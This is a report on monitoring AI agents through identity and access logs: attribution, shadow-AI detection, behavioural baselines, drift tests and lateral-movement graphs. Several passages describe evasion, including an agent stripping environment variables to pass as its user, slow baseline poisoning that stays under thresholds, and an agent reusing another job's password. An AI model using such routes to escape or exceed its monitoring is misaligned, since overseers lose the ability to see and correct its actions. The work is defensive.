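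The task field helps an investigator interpret the query. Help Net Security's article notes that a record of an agent opening a file captures the action, while the assignment helps explain whether the agent had a reason to open it. Here the assignment gives the agent a reason to look at one employee's payments, but it read 40 rows. That may be harmless if, say, the database returns rows in batches, but it gives the investigator something specific to check. The decision field is also useful because a refused request can show what an agent was trying to reach.

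Researchers, AI developers and government bodies from several countries worked out similar requirements after a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Under their principle of traceable identity, an organisation should be able to tell which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. They want each agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time.

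The Singapore guidance divides the work among several parties. The model's developer should announce material changes, such as further training, so that the company running the agent can have its identity attested again. The agent's developer should build in proof of who delegated authority and how much. Cloud platforms should tie credentials to the environment in which the agent runs, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. The company running the agent should manage its credentials and decide what happens if the agent is still running after the session of the user who authorised it ends. If Maria changed departments while the agent was still working on EXP-2291, its authority could expire, pass to her successor or require fresh approval. The guidance calls for a clear policy but does not prescribe one, and its contributors describe their findings as exploratory.

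### An engineer and an agent on one laptop

A person and an agent are especially hard to tell apart when the agent runs on that person's own computer and uses the same login. AWS has been adding detail to its logs for years. AWS (2021) introduced a "source identity" attribute to show who is acting when several people use the same role, and CloudTrail logs it for most actions. Before that, an investigator might have had to piece together several log entries from several accounts. A later feature, trusted identity propagation, put the user's ID in the `onBehalfOf` field, but according to AWS's documentation, not all of its services log this field.

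In late 2026, AWS enhanced the feature so that CloudTrail can also record facts supplied by a company's own identity provider, the system that vouches for its users. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration that uses this to distinguish an engineer from the engineer's agent:

1. Someone or something on the laptop runs an AWS command, which requests credentials from a small program that Steele supplies.
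2. The program looks for traces of an agent in the environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to another when it starts it. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Amp each put a session or thread identifier there.
3. The program proves to the identity provider that it is an untampered copy. Steele relies here on App Attest, which Apple brought to the Mac with macOS 27.
4. The identity provider issues a token that names the user and any agent the program found. AWS accepts the token and copies these details into CloudTrail.

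In the log entry that Steele published, the user is "aidan" and the agent is "amp". The entry also contains the agent's session ID, the laptop's serial number and the type of evidence ("env", for environment variables). It has no field for the model version or task, but the session ID leads to the conversation in which the engineer gave the agent its instructions. A company could also use these details to control access, for example by letting the engineer, but not the engineer's agent, read certain files.

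App Attest shows that the genuine program checked for an agent, but it doesn't show that the result was correct. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" because a malicious agent could run the command with a clean set of variables and detach the command from the agent's own process. CloudTrail would then attribute the agent's action to the engineer. A dishonest engineer could probably set the variable by hand and blame the agent for the engineer's own action. The method is useful for Steele's intended purpose, which is improving operations on laptops that the company partly trusts, but an investigator who suspects deliberate deception would need other evidence.

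### What detailed records reveal about people

The fields that make an agent's actions understandable can also expose the person behind them. Flanagan contrasts two records of someone looking for a flight. One shows that the person visited several airline websites. The other shows that they told an agent to find a flight that suited a medical condition, stayed under a certain price and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out, all of which a task field could contain.

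Some products record much more than a task. *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026) reports that an AWS service that lets agents operate office software on a virtual desktop now logs the identities of the agent and the employee it acts for. It also captures the screen just before each action, then assembles the images into a video with an AI-written summary. AWS suggests using the service for insurance claims and patient records, so the captures could contain the private details of patients who never used an agent.

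A company can reduce the exposure without giving up attribution. It could put only the task number in the access log and keep the description in a separate system that fewer people can read. It could also withhold Maria's name when its agent deals with an outside service. Flanagan notes that the service can verify an agent's authority without identifying who granted it.

Deletion is harder because removing an entry breaks a hash chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive content of each entry. If someone has a right to erasure, the gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the row, so the chain stays intact. The investigator can still see that an entry existed, but she can no longer use the deleted content.

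### Agents that nobody registered

All of this assumes that the company knows about the agent. If an employee writes a short script around a language model, or installs a coding agent without asking, the resulting agent acts under the employee's own account.

Such an agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands in between. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that this behaviour is not enough to recognise it, because an agent can have a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves identically but talks to a service that is not AI. In one of their pairs, the same Python script connects either to Anthropic's model service or to an index of Python packages.

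A program p leaves traces x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)), where β(p) is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι(p) is the identities of the software and of the services it contacts. Suppose an agent a and a harmless program b behave identically, so that β(a) = β(b). Any detector f that uses only β must then give f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless program.

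Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows that checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service and whether the same program runs commands through a shell. It also looks at configuration files, installed software and traces of past use. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for AI services.

The researchers tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, including three twins and five ordinary development tasks. The agents contacted real AI services with invalid keys, so no model answered. Most of the agents also sent harmless commands to a shell. The researchers ran the whole set five times and counted a program as flagged if a detector caught it in most runs.

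| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule: a script runner with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule: any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins, along with `npm install`, a command developers use every day to install packages. This supports the argument about simple rules like these. Canale and Soulis did not test a more refined behavioural detector, which might separate real agents from real scripts, for example by the rhythm in which a model streams its answers.

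The detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Two of the agents appeared in only three of five runs, and Canale and Soulis had already corrected the detector's mistakes from earlier runs on the same programs. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate has a lower bound of 74%. The scans also ran within seconds of each agent's start, but in normal use the detector scans hourly.

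In separate experiments, detection depended on timing. An agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between appeared in only 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. Some AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the detector can recognise them only while Windows keeps a record of the name the program looked up. The researchers kept twelve such connections open for six minutes, and the detector could not identify any of them after 295 seconds. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.

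When the detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice that they must acknowledge. It logs the acknowledgement but doesn't block the agent. The company then knows which tool is running and on whose account, and can decide whether to remove or register it. Until the company registers the agent, the payroll database will keep logging the agent's queries under the employee's name.

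## How does a monitor learn what is normal for an agent?

Once the company has registered its agents and their requests reach the logs under separate names, a monitor can learn what each one usually does. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, writes in *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep* that this takes the same skills as existing behaviour analytics. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose features, which are the measurable properties of activity that the monitor will compare.
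2. Collect records over a training period.
3. Fit a model, which means estimating from those records how often each kind of activity occurs.
4. Score new activity by how far it departs from the model.
5. Set a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alert.

All the figures for the invoice agent in these steps are invented.

### Choosing features

*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the inputs, outputs and order of an agent's tool calls. A company can collect these at a gateway between the agent and its tools, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. For the invoice agent, the features might be:

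| Feature | Usual value | Example of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Mail, ledger, vendor registry | First query to payroll |
| Action | Read purchase orders, create payment requests | Delete a purchase order |
| Volume | 50 purchase orders an hour, standard deviation 10 | 90 in an hour |
| Order of calls | Open message, read purchase order, create payment request | Create a payment request without reading a purchase order |
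| Partners | Maria and two clerks | A request from a marketing agent |

The order of calls can reveal a problem even when each call is routine. The invoice agent opens messages and creates payment requests all day, so only the missing purchase order is unusual. *Agent Drift* (2026) measures such changes by edit distance, the number of calls one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another. Leaving out the purchase order gives a distance of 1. The paper also compares how often an agent uses each tool and what values it passes, which for the invoice agent would include payment amounts.

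Several signs of a stolen employee account work poorly for agents. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security chief at the analytics company Exabeam notes that an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m., call dozens of services within seconds and generate a lot of activity. Location is also weaker evidence for agents. If an employee logs in from Oslo and an hour later from Lima, their password has probably been stolen, but a cloud platform may restart an agent in another region at any time. A network address can still help expose an agent's stolen key.

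Working hours can still help with an agent that runs on a schedule. Simon Hunt, product chief at the security company Securonix, includes operating times among the signals worth watching. Operating times would add little for the invoice agent, which works day and night.

Other features may be stronger signals for agents than for people. The invoice agent uses three resources and repeats one task hundreds of times a day, so it can build up a long and regular history within days. A clerk's history is less regular because clerks change projects, cover for colleagues and look things up out of curiosity.

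### Scoring a call by its surprise

Suppose the agent could contact five resources: the ledger (which includes the purchase orders), mail, the vendor registry, payroll and the source-code store. A simple model counts the calls to each, and scores a new call as

surprise = −log₂((n + 1) / (N + K))

where n is the number of earlier calls to that resource, N is the number of earlier calls to all resources, and K is the number of resources. The fraction estimates the probability that the next call goes to that resource. Adding 1 to each count keeps the estimate above zero for a resource the agent has never used, which would otherwise have an infinite score. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that the estimated probability is half as large.

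After 10,000 calls, the scores are:

| Resource | Earlier calls | Estimated probability | Surprise of the next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 7,000 | 0.70 | 0.5 bits |
| Mail | 2,900 | 0.29 | 1.8 bits |
| Vendor registry | 100 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| Payroll | 0 | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits |
| Source-code store | 0 | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits |

With a threshold of 10 bits, the monitor would raise an alert for the payroll query at 02:14 but not for the agent's routine work. Lowering the threshold to 6 bits would also flag every call to the vendor registry, which make up about 100 in every 10,000 calls.

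The threshold often depends on how much time staff have to review alerts. *Temporal Anomaly Detection* (Gutflaish, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) ranks periods of database activity by score and suggests that if an analyst can study ten events a day, they should be shown the top ten. This keeps the workload constant, but the analyst will see ten events even on a day when nothing is wrong.

The score measures rarity, not harm, so the payroll query would score 13.3 bits even if Maria had asked for it. The estimate for an unused resource is also little more than a convention. If a general office assistant opened a resource it had never used before in one of every 100 calls, the formula would still give each of those calls a probability of around one in 10,000, and the monitor would raise about 100 alerts in 10,000 calls. A better model would estimate how often the assistant opens new resources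 and lower the score accordingly.

Normal activity also varies with the hour and the day. Gutflaish and colleagues studied two months of records from a live database system with thousands of users and tables and about 20,000 events an hour. Their method first learns one overall model of who uses which table. It then predicts how surprising each hour's activity should be under that model, from facts such as the time of day and the day of the week, and scores the hour by the gap between the predicted and actual surprise.

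The same correction could work for a single agent. Suppose the invoice agent's calls average 0.9 bits in an ordinary hour and 1.5 bits on the last day of the month, when the company updates its suppliers' details. An hour averaging 1.5 bits would then be suspicious on the 12th but not on the 31st. Since the method counts gaps in both directions, an unusually predictable hour on the 31st would also score high.

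### Agents without a history

Suppose the company starts a new instance of the invoice agent, which makes five calls to the ledger and then queries payroll. With N = 5 and K = 5, the payroll query scores −log₂(1/10), or 3.3 bits. A monitor with a threshold of 10 bits would miss it. The instance would have to make 1,019 calls before the first use of any resource could score 10 bits.

Lowering the threshold to 3 bits would not help, because the instance's first call to mail would also score 3.3 bits. The monitor has too little history to distinguish mail from payroll, which is known as the cold-start problem. This problem would be especially common under Huang and colleagues' proposal to give every run of a short-lived agent, and every copy of an agent, its own identity.

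Exabeam acknowledges this limit in its white paper *Agent Behavior Analytics*. Its baselines typically take about 14 days to form, although some detection rules require 7 or 28 days and others require none. An agent that runs for only hours or days can stop before its baseline is ready, so rules that depend on the baseline never apply to it.

*AI Agents Are the New Detection Problem Nobody Designed For* (Chelmo, 2026), also from Exabeam, recommends watching for first-time behaviour while baselines are still forming. But everything a new instance does is a first, so these alerts are useful only if the monitor checks whether any agent of that type has behaved that way before.

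The company can do this by pooling the history of all its invoice agents. Let q be the probability of a call to a given resource, which the monitor estimates by applying the earlier formula to all the type's past calls. If those calls match the table above, q is 0.0001 for payroll and 0.29 for mail. The score for one instance becomes

surprise = −log₂((n + m·q) / (N + m))

where m sets how much weight the type's history gets, measured in calls. With m = 100, the new instance's first payroll query scores 13.4 bits instead of 3.3, while its first call to mail scores only 1.9. As the instance makes more calls, N grows and its own history gradually takes over. The earlier formula is a special case in which m = K and every resource starts out equally likely.

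Pooling depends on the instances doing the same work. If 60 of the other invoice agents' 10,000 calls had been legitimate payroll queries to investigate duplicate payments, the type's score for payroll would fall to 7.4 bits. A hijacked instance could then read salaries without crossing the 10-bit threshold.

A monitor can also use the history of other types of identities. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) explains Poisson factorisation, a method which assumes that computer users with similar roles behave similarly. The method uses the records to infer each user's and each computer's scores on a set of hidden features. To get the expected number of connections between a user and a computer, it multiplies their scores on each feature and adds the products.

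Suppose the method finds two features that roughly match finance work and software development. If the invoice agent scores 4 and 0 on them, and the ledger scores 3 and 0.1, the agent is expected to call the ledger 4 × 3 + 0 × 0.1 = 12 times. If the source-code store scores 0.1 and 5, the expected number of calls to it is 0.4. A few calls may be enough to place a new agent among the finance identities, and the monitor can then predict how often that agent will call resources it has not yet used.

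Cold starts are common even on networks used mainly by people. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) applies such a model to login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the weeks after the 56-day training period, 11,418 new pairs of user and computer appeared in one set of links and 12,080 in another. About 30% of the first group and 25% of the second involved a user or computer missing from the training data. A company that creates new agent identities every hour would probably see a larger share of such pairs.

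### Detecting gradual drift

An agent's behaviour can also change without any single call standing out. In the training period, the invoice agent made 70% of its calls to the ledger, 29% to mail and 1% to the vendor registry. Suppose that in a later week the shares are 55%, 30% and 15%. No resource is new, and each call to the vendor registry still scores 6.6 bits, well under the threshold.

Comparing the two sets of shares reveals the change. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new shares p from the baseline shares q:

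D = Σ p · log₂(p / q)

= 0.55 · log₂(0.55/0.70) + 0.30 · log₂(0.30/0.29) + 0.15 · log₂(0.15/0.01)

≈ −0.19 + 0.01 + 0.59 = 0.41 bits

The divergence is the average extra surprise per call from using the old baseline for the new week. It is zero if the shares have not changed. Chance variation in a week of 1,000 calls would typically produce about 0.001 bits, so 0.41 bits is a large change. With only ten calls, chance would produce about 0.1 bits, so this measure is also less reliable for short-lived agents.

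The divergence doesn't explain the change. The company may have taken on many new suppliers, or an attacker may be using the agent to change suppliers' bank details.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on a simulated agent with six tools. Over 300 steps, the share of calls to the two safest tools fell from 72% to 26%, while the share to two moderately risky tools rose from 20% to 70%. Every call was permitted, so there were no access violations to report. A score that combined the divergence with the tools' average risk and the depth of delegation rose from 0.154 to 0.217.

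In all of Fernandez's experiments, the monitor detected the drift between 9 and 258 steps after it began. The conditions were favourable because he created the drift himself and the most realistic agent chose its tools by fixed rules, so its normal behaviour varied less than a language model's would. The score of 0.154 also came from the same early steps as the baseline, which leaves a fairly small gap between normal and drifted behaviour.

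Comparing whole weeks delays detection. A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, instead updates a running total after every call. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the test to the reasoning steps of language models, gives the rule:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ), where Zᵢ = log(f₁ / f₀)

Here f₀ is the probability of the latest call under the baseline, and f₁ is its probability under a changed pattern the monitor is meant to detect. The total starts at zero, cannot fall below zero, and triggers an alert when it reaches a threshold.

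Suppose the monitor tests for the shift to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, using base-2 logarithms. Each vendor call adds 3.9 to the total, each mail call adds 0.05, and each ledger call subtracts 0.35. While the agent follows its baseline, the total changes by an average of −0.19 per call and keeps returning to zero. After the shift, it rises by an average of 0.41 per call, which equals the divergence, so it reaches a threshold of 10 after about 25 calls.

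Raising the threshold to 20 would roughly double the delay but make false alarms much rarer. If the baseline is correct and the calls are independent, the average gap between false alarms would be at least 1,024 calls with the lower threshold and more than a million with the higher one. An agent's calls are not really independent because it works through tasks in sequence, so the real gaps could be shorter.

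According to *Trivium* (2026), the expected time to detect a change grows as the divergence shrinks, and the guarantee holds only for changes above some minimum size. With a divergence of 0.04 bits, the invoice agent would make about 250 calls before the total reached 10. Someone also has to specify the changed pattern in advance, and the test may miss a change in another direction.

### When the training period already contains misuse

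The training records show what an agent did, but the agent may have been misbehaving from the start. Gutflaish and colleagues base their method on the assumption that anomalous periods are very rare in the training data. If the invoice agent had made one improper payroll query during its training period, the next one would still score 12.3 bits. If 100 of its 10,000 calls had been improper payroll queries, the next one would score 6.6 bits, the same as a routine call to the vendor registry.

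Steady misuse is more dangerous to a baseline than a single burst of misuse, because it may never produce the sharp deviation that a monitor is looking for. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that operators design many automated programs to run quietly and persistently, with stable patterns that resemble legitimate use.

If a company regularly retrains its monitor, an attacker can also poison it by adding activity that gradually shifts the baseline until the intended misuse looks normal. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) recounts an optimistic earlier result that, for a detector that remembers all past data, the number of planted records needed grows exponentially with the size of the shift. The paper itself analyses detectors that remember only a limited number of records, in which honest data eventually drop out of memory and stop counteracting the shift.

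Suppose an attacker raises the vendor registry's share of the invoice agent's calls by one percentage point a week, from 1% to 15% over 14 weeks, and lowers the ledger's share by the same amount. A monitor that compared each week with the one before would never measure a divergence above 0.006 bits, but the final week diverges from the original baseline by about 0.41 bits.

Keeping the original baseline would therefore expose the attack. Fernandez fixes his baseline when the company authorises the agent and never updates it. A fixed baseline can become outdated, though, because the agent's job can legitimately change. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no method can certify that a threshold still has its old error rate after such drift. A company could compare the agent's current behaviour with both its original and its recent behaviour, and have someone review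 any large difference before accepting a new baseline.

For the invoice agent, a person can also check the training data directly. The agent's owner could review the short list of resources it used and ask why payroll was there. This would be harder for a general assistant, whose list might have hundreds of resources, many opened only once.

### What commercial products measure

Security companies began selling this kind of analysis for agents in 2025. Exabeam introduced its first version that September, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage*, and says it was the first company to apply behaviour analytics to agents. By late 2026 it had several competitors, which measure many of the features described above.

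Microsoft says its identity-protection service learns a baseline for each agent and flags access to unfamiliar resources, sudden increases in sign-ins, and failed attempts to reach resources the agent is not authorised to use. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user whose account looks compromised. Microsoft lists all these detections as "offline", so they come after the sign-in that triggered them and cannot stop it.

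Exabeam says it looks for changes in the rate of API calls, the order of tool calls, and the use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. It acknowledges in its white paper that an agent with several credentials may appear as several identities, such as "API_KEY_12345" in one log and "svc-agent-bot" in another, with half of its behaviour in each baseline. Hunt says Securonix's approach covers the amount of data an agent retrieves, the repositories and tools it uses, and the people it deals with. He adds that a deviation may be a legitimate change in how people use the agent.

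Not every product builds a baseline for each agent. A shorter Exabeam brief, also called *Agent Behavior Analytics*, describes models that look for risky actions "instead of profiling individual agents". The company's column in TechRadar, however, calls for judging whether behaviour is unusual for the specific agent. CrowdStrike (2026) promises to learn the normal behaviour of every agent and of the person who runs it. The company announced this feature on 4 November, scheduled it for the fourth quarter and did not list it among the features "available today".

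Some newer products also use a language model as a judge. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a research survey, distinguishes detectors that rely on explicit signals, such as unusual call counts, from monitors that interpret an agent's actions in the context of its task. Google combines both approaches in Agent Anomaly Detection, which is in private preview. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, fast statistical models first flag unusual sessions. A second layer reasons about those sessions and explains its verdict, and a third examines individual tool calls.

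*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an inventory agent that a user asks for 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same permitted tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This causes no errors and breaks no explicit policy, but the pattern of use is unusual. The second layer can then check whether the user's request explains the pattern. This may reduce false alarms, but the second layer can't catch an attack that the first layer didn't flag.

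None of these companies' descriptions gives the share of harmless sessions that the product flags (the false-positive rate) or the share of misuse that it catches. Help Net Security's *Exeon expands threat detection to shadow AI and autonomous agents* (2026) reports that Exeon's product uses a company's existing data sources to detect deviations from expected behaviour, but it also omits both figures.

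Google Cloud attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each finding and defines the score as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. To rely on it, a customer would need to know that about nine in ten findings with a score of 0.9 are real.

Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* is a partial exception, presenting results from the company's internal tests. The system checks an agent's successive steps for dangerous activity but does not learn a baseline for each agent, so its results provide little evidence of how well such baselines work.

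Organisations have mixed views of their own monitoring. The security company Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, surveyed 525 professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining 'normal' agent behavior*, 43.6% found it difficult to define normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security reports that nearly half rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining agent baselines, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. About half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Because respondents rated their own organisations, the survey measures their confidence in their monitoring more than its accuracy.

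Customers may soon be able to measure part of the error rate themselves. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec said Google is working on letting users write their own detectors and check their accuracy on past traffic. The invoice company could run a detector over a month of records it believes are harmless and count the alerts. It would also need records of real or staged attacks to measure how much misuse the detector misses.

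## How do lateral movement and privilege misuse appear in identity records?

A baseline describes one identity at a time, so a monitor that relies on baselines can miss an attack that uses two identities. For example, if invoice-agent queries payroll with payroll-export's password, the query appears only in payroll-export's record. To catch this, the monitor has to connect the two identities, which security researchers usually do with an access graph.

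### Two identities on one machine

In an access graph, the nodes are identities and machines, and each login or call adds a timestamped edge from one node to another. *CSTS* (2026), which proposes a common structure for security records, also represents credentials and processes as nodes. Lateral movement appears in such a graph as a path that doesn't fit the usual role of the identity or machine.

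Suppose the invoice agent and the payroll export both run on the machine fin-12, and the export reads its password from a configuration file that several finance programs share. The night's records might be:

| Time | Recorded by | Record | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | Payroll database | payroll-export, from fin-12, read 1,900 rows | This is the nightly job |
| 02:12 | Operating system on fin-12 | invoice-agent's process read `jobs.conf` | The file also holds the agent's own settings |
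| 02:14 | Payroll database | payroll-export, from fin-12, read 40 rows | The account, machine and table are the same as at 02:05 |

The attack is a path through these records:

```
invoice-agent → jobs.conf → payroll-export → payroll database
```

The operating system recorded the first edge and the database recorded the last. No system recorded the middle one, where the agent took a password from the file and began to act as payroll-export. The two-minute gap hints at this step, but the export may have run again after an error.

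Settling the question requires identifying which workload used the password, and the database can't do that from the password alone. If fin-12 also logs which process opens each network connection, the monitor can trace the 02:14 connection to the agent's process or to a script the agent started.

The attack would be easier to spot if the export normally ran on another machine. The database log would then contain a new edge, with payroll-export connecting from fin-12 for the first time. A thief who replays a stolen token from another machine can leave the same kind of trace. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this threat for multi-agent systems.

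Process records can also miss lateral movement. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) examines records of staged attacks on a simulated company network. Earlier researchers had labelled the connections made by known malicious processes and their descendants, and only 15 of those connections were lateral movement. By also inspecting the logs by hand, Larroche found 249. Some machines had no logs, and some attacks used a Windows management service that opened the connection on the attacker's behalf. Process records could likewise fail to link an agent to a connection that it asks a shared gateway or job scheduler to make.

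### Following people's logins at Dropbox

The main evidence for linking identities comes from employees' logins. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) studied 784 million logins over 15 months at the file-storage company Dropbox, made by 634 accounts between 2,327 machines. Even with routine traffic removed, flagging every connection between machines that was absent from recent history would have produced about 1,600 alerts a month. Many of these logins were harmless, such as those by on-call employees maintaining machines they rarely used.

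Their system, Hopper, looks for a path of logins with two properties:

1. At some point, the person behind the path switches to credentials that are not their own.
2. The path reaches a machine that this person could not access with their own credentials.

The reasoning is that an attacker usually moves because the first victim lacks the access the attacker wants. But a login record names only the account, so Hopper has to infer who was behind it. Suppose an attacker controls Alice's laptop, logs in to server Y as Alice, steals Bob's credentials there and uses them to log in to server Z. The log on Z contains only Bob's name. Hopper works backwards:

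1. It finds every login to Y in the 24 hours before the login to Z. Dropbox limits remote sessions to 24 hours.
2. It repeats the search from the source of each of those logins until it reaches the start of the path.
3. If the path starts at a laptop, it treats the laptop's owner as the person responsible.
4. It checks whether the account name changes along the path.

If Alice was the only user who had logged in to Y, the switch to Bob's credentials is clear. Hopper then raises an alert if the path includes any machine that Alice has not used in the past 30 days. If Bob had also logged in to Y that day, he may have made the login to Z himself. In such cases, Hopper scores how rare the path is and raises an alert only if the path ranks among the most suspicious of the past month.

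Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its data, so the researchers tested Hopper on 326 simulated attacks and one attack by the company's red team, security staff who act as attackers. Hopper detected 309 of the 327, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier method produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when it caught the same number of attacks. Nine of the 18 missed attacks involved wrong information about a machine or its owner, and the other nine followed routes that legitimate users had already taken on at least three days.

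The red team's attack is a fairer test than the simulations because the red team chose its own route. Some simulated attacks ended only when the attacker reached a machine that the first victim could not use, which is what Hopper is designed to detect.

The results also provide little evidence about software. Ho and colleagues removed about 30 repetitive connections between programs, which accounted for more than 16 million logins, after Dropbox's security team had reviewed the list. They also discarded about 42,000 cases in which an employee legitimately used a service account. The nine false alarms a day come from the 0.4% of logins that remained after all the filtering, most of which were made by people.

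### The Los Alamos logins

Dropbox's records are private, so many researchers use the Los Alamos login records mentioned earlier. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* covers 58 days on the laboratory's internal network, with 12,425 users, 17,684 computers and 1.65 billion events of all kinds. A red team attacked the network during that period, and a separate file lists its known compromises in this form:

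```
151648,U748@DOM1,C17693,C728
```

The attackers used account U748 to get from computer C17693 to computer C728 on the second day, 151,648 seconds into the data. Larroche counts 702 malicious events among 369,569,626 remote logins, or about one in 526,000. Nearly all 702 came from C17693 and belonged to a single intrusion, so a detector that does well on this data has mainly detected that intrusion.

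*Euler* (King and Huang, 2023) presents a detector that learns which computers normally connect. It divides the logs into short periods and builds a graph for each. One neural network summarises each computer's connections as a list of numbers, and another tracks how these lists change over time. Euler uses the lists for two computers to estimate the probability of a connection between them, and flags observed connections that were improbable. This resembles a surprise score, but the estimate also uses the connections of neighbouring computers.

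In *Replication*, Bouček and Husák reran Euler on the Los Alamos data, where it caught about 90% of malicious connections and flagged 0.57% of harmless ones. On the simulated company network, it caught only 13% of malicious connections.

Larroche argues that the usual test on the Los Alamos data is too easy. King and Huang had kept only logins that used NTLM, an older Windows protocol, because that was what the red team happened to use. Removing the other logins also removes many chances for a false alarm, but a defender would not know in advance which protocol an attacker will choose. Larroche put all remote logins back and tested Euler again, along with Argus, a later detector of the same general type:

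| Detector | Average precision in the original test | Average precision with all remote logins |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Argus | 32.27% | 0.09% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and average precision is the mean of that share as the alert threshold falls and the detector catches more of the attack. Euler scored a malicious login higher than a harmless one about 98% of the time. But out of roughly 370 million logins, the other 2% amounts to about 7 million harmless logins that scored higher than a typical malicious one.

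A second filter might remove many of these. King and Huang report that passing Euler's output to a further alerting step raised precision from 0.243 to 0.986 on real network traffic. Larroche did not test that step.

Newer detectors have not clearly solved the problem. *CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) treats a chain of connected computers as a sentence and trains a small language model to fill in missing computers. It reports an average precision of 76% on the Los Alamos data, more than three times Argus's score under the same conditions. However, it too kept only NTLM logins, and only from the first 14 days.

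They also had to draw their training data from all of those 14 days instead of only the period before the attack. Many computers first appear in the logs during or after the attack, and the model can't represent a computer that was absent from its training data, which is a severe form of the cold-start problem.

*Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (Larroche, 2025) applies a model that other researchers had trained on general knowledge graphs, without any security training. An analyst who checked its ten most suspicious connections every hour, or 240 a day, would have found 18% of the distinct malicious connections. That may be enough to uncover an intrusion, since an attacker usually makes several moves and an investigator can use one to look for the others.

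More varied attack data would make these comparisons more informative. *LMDG* (2025) describes software that generates both harmless activity and multi-stage attacks and automatically labels the resulting logs.

### Three forms of privilege misuse

In lateral movement, the attacker changes identity or machine. Privilege misuse can happen under one identity on one machine, so the access graph may contain no unusual path. What the records reveal depends on the agent's permissions and on how it has used them before:

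| Case | Example | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | The invoice agent has no access to payroll but queries it anyway | A log of refusals |
| First use of an old permission | The agent has had access to payroll since January and uses it for the first time in December | The history of that identity |
| Routine use for the wrong purpose | The agent often looks up bank details for expense claims, and now looks up a director's for an attacker | The agent's task |

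A refused request is, strictly speaking, only attempted misuse. It is the easiest case to detect because the database has already compared the request with the agent's permissions, so the monitor doesn't need a baseline. The monitor does need a record of the refusals, which some data sets leave out, such as Hopper's, which contains only successful logins. A single refusal is weak evidence of bad intent, because agents often try several routes to a goal. Refusals from five unrelated systems during one invoice task would be stronger evidence.

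When an agent first uses a permission it has long held, the database allows the query and logs it as a success. The query looks unusual only when compared with the identity's own history, for example through a high surprise score. Unused permissions are probably common. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a research survey, warns of agents that hold broad or long-lived permissions beyond what their tasks need.

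A company can find these permissions in advance by comparing what each agent may do with the log of what it has done. Before removing the unused ones, the company should check whether any are needed for rare but legitimate work, such as a year-end report. With the unused permissions removed, the December query would be refused.

An agent that uses its routine access for the wrong purpose may leave nothing unusual in the identity records. The lookup of the director's bank details has the usual name, table, time and volume. It stands out only if the monitor has data showing that the current task concerns employee 4471, who is not the director.

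Privilege misuse can happen without an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents on shared systems, where each agent is responsible for its own part but access control lets it change the others' parts too. In the paper's cases, an agent changes something that belongs to another agent and sets back that agent's work, though it could have finished its own task without the change. The system records a successful action under the correct name and no refusal.

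The paper argues that the company could not be expected to set narrower permissions, because assignments can change hourly and no organisation rewrites its access policies for every ticket. This argument does not apply to agents tightly confined to one task at a time, and the invoice agent could perhaps be one of those.

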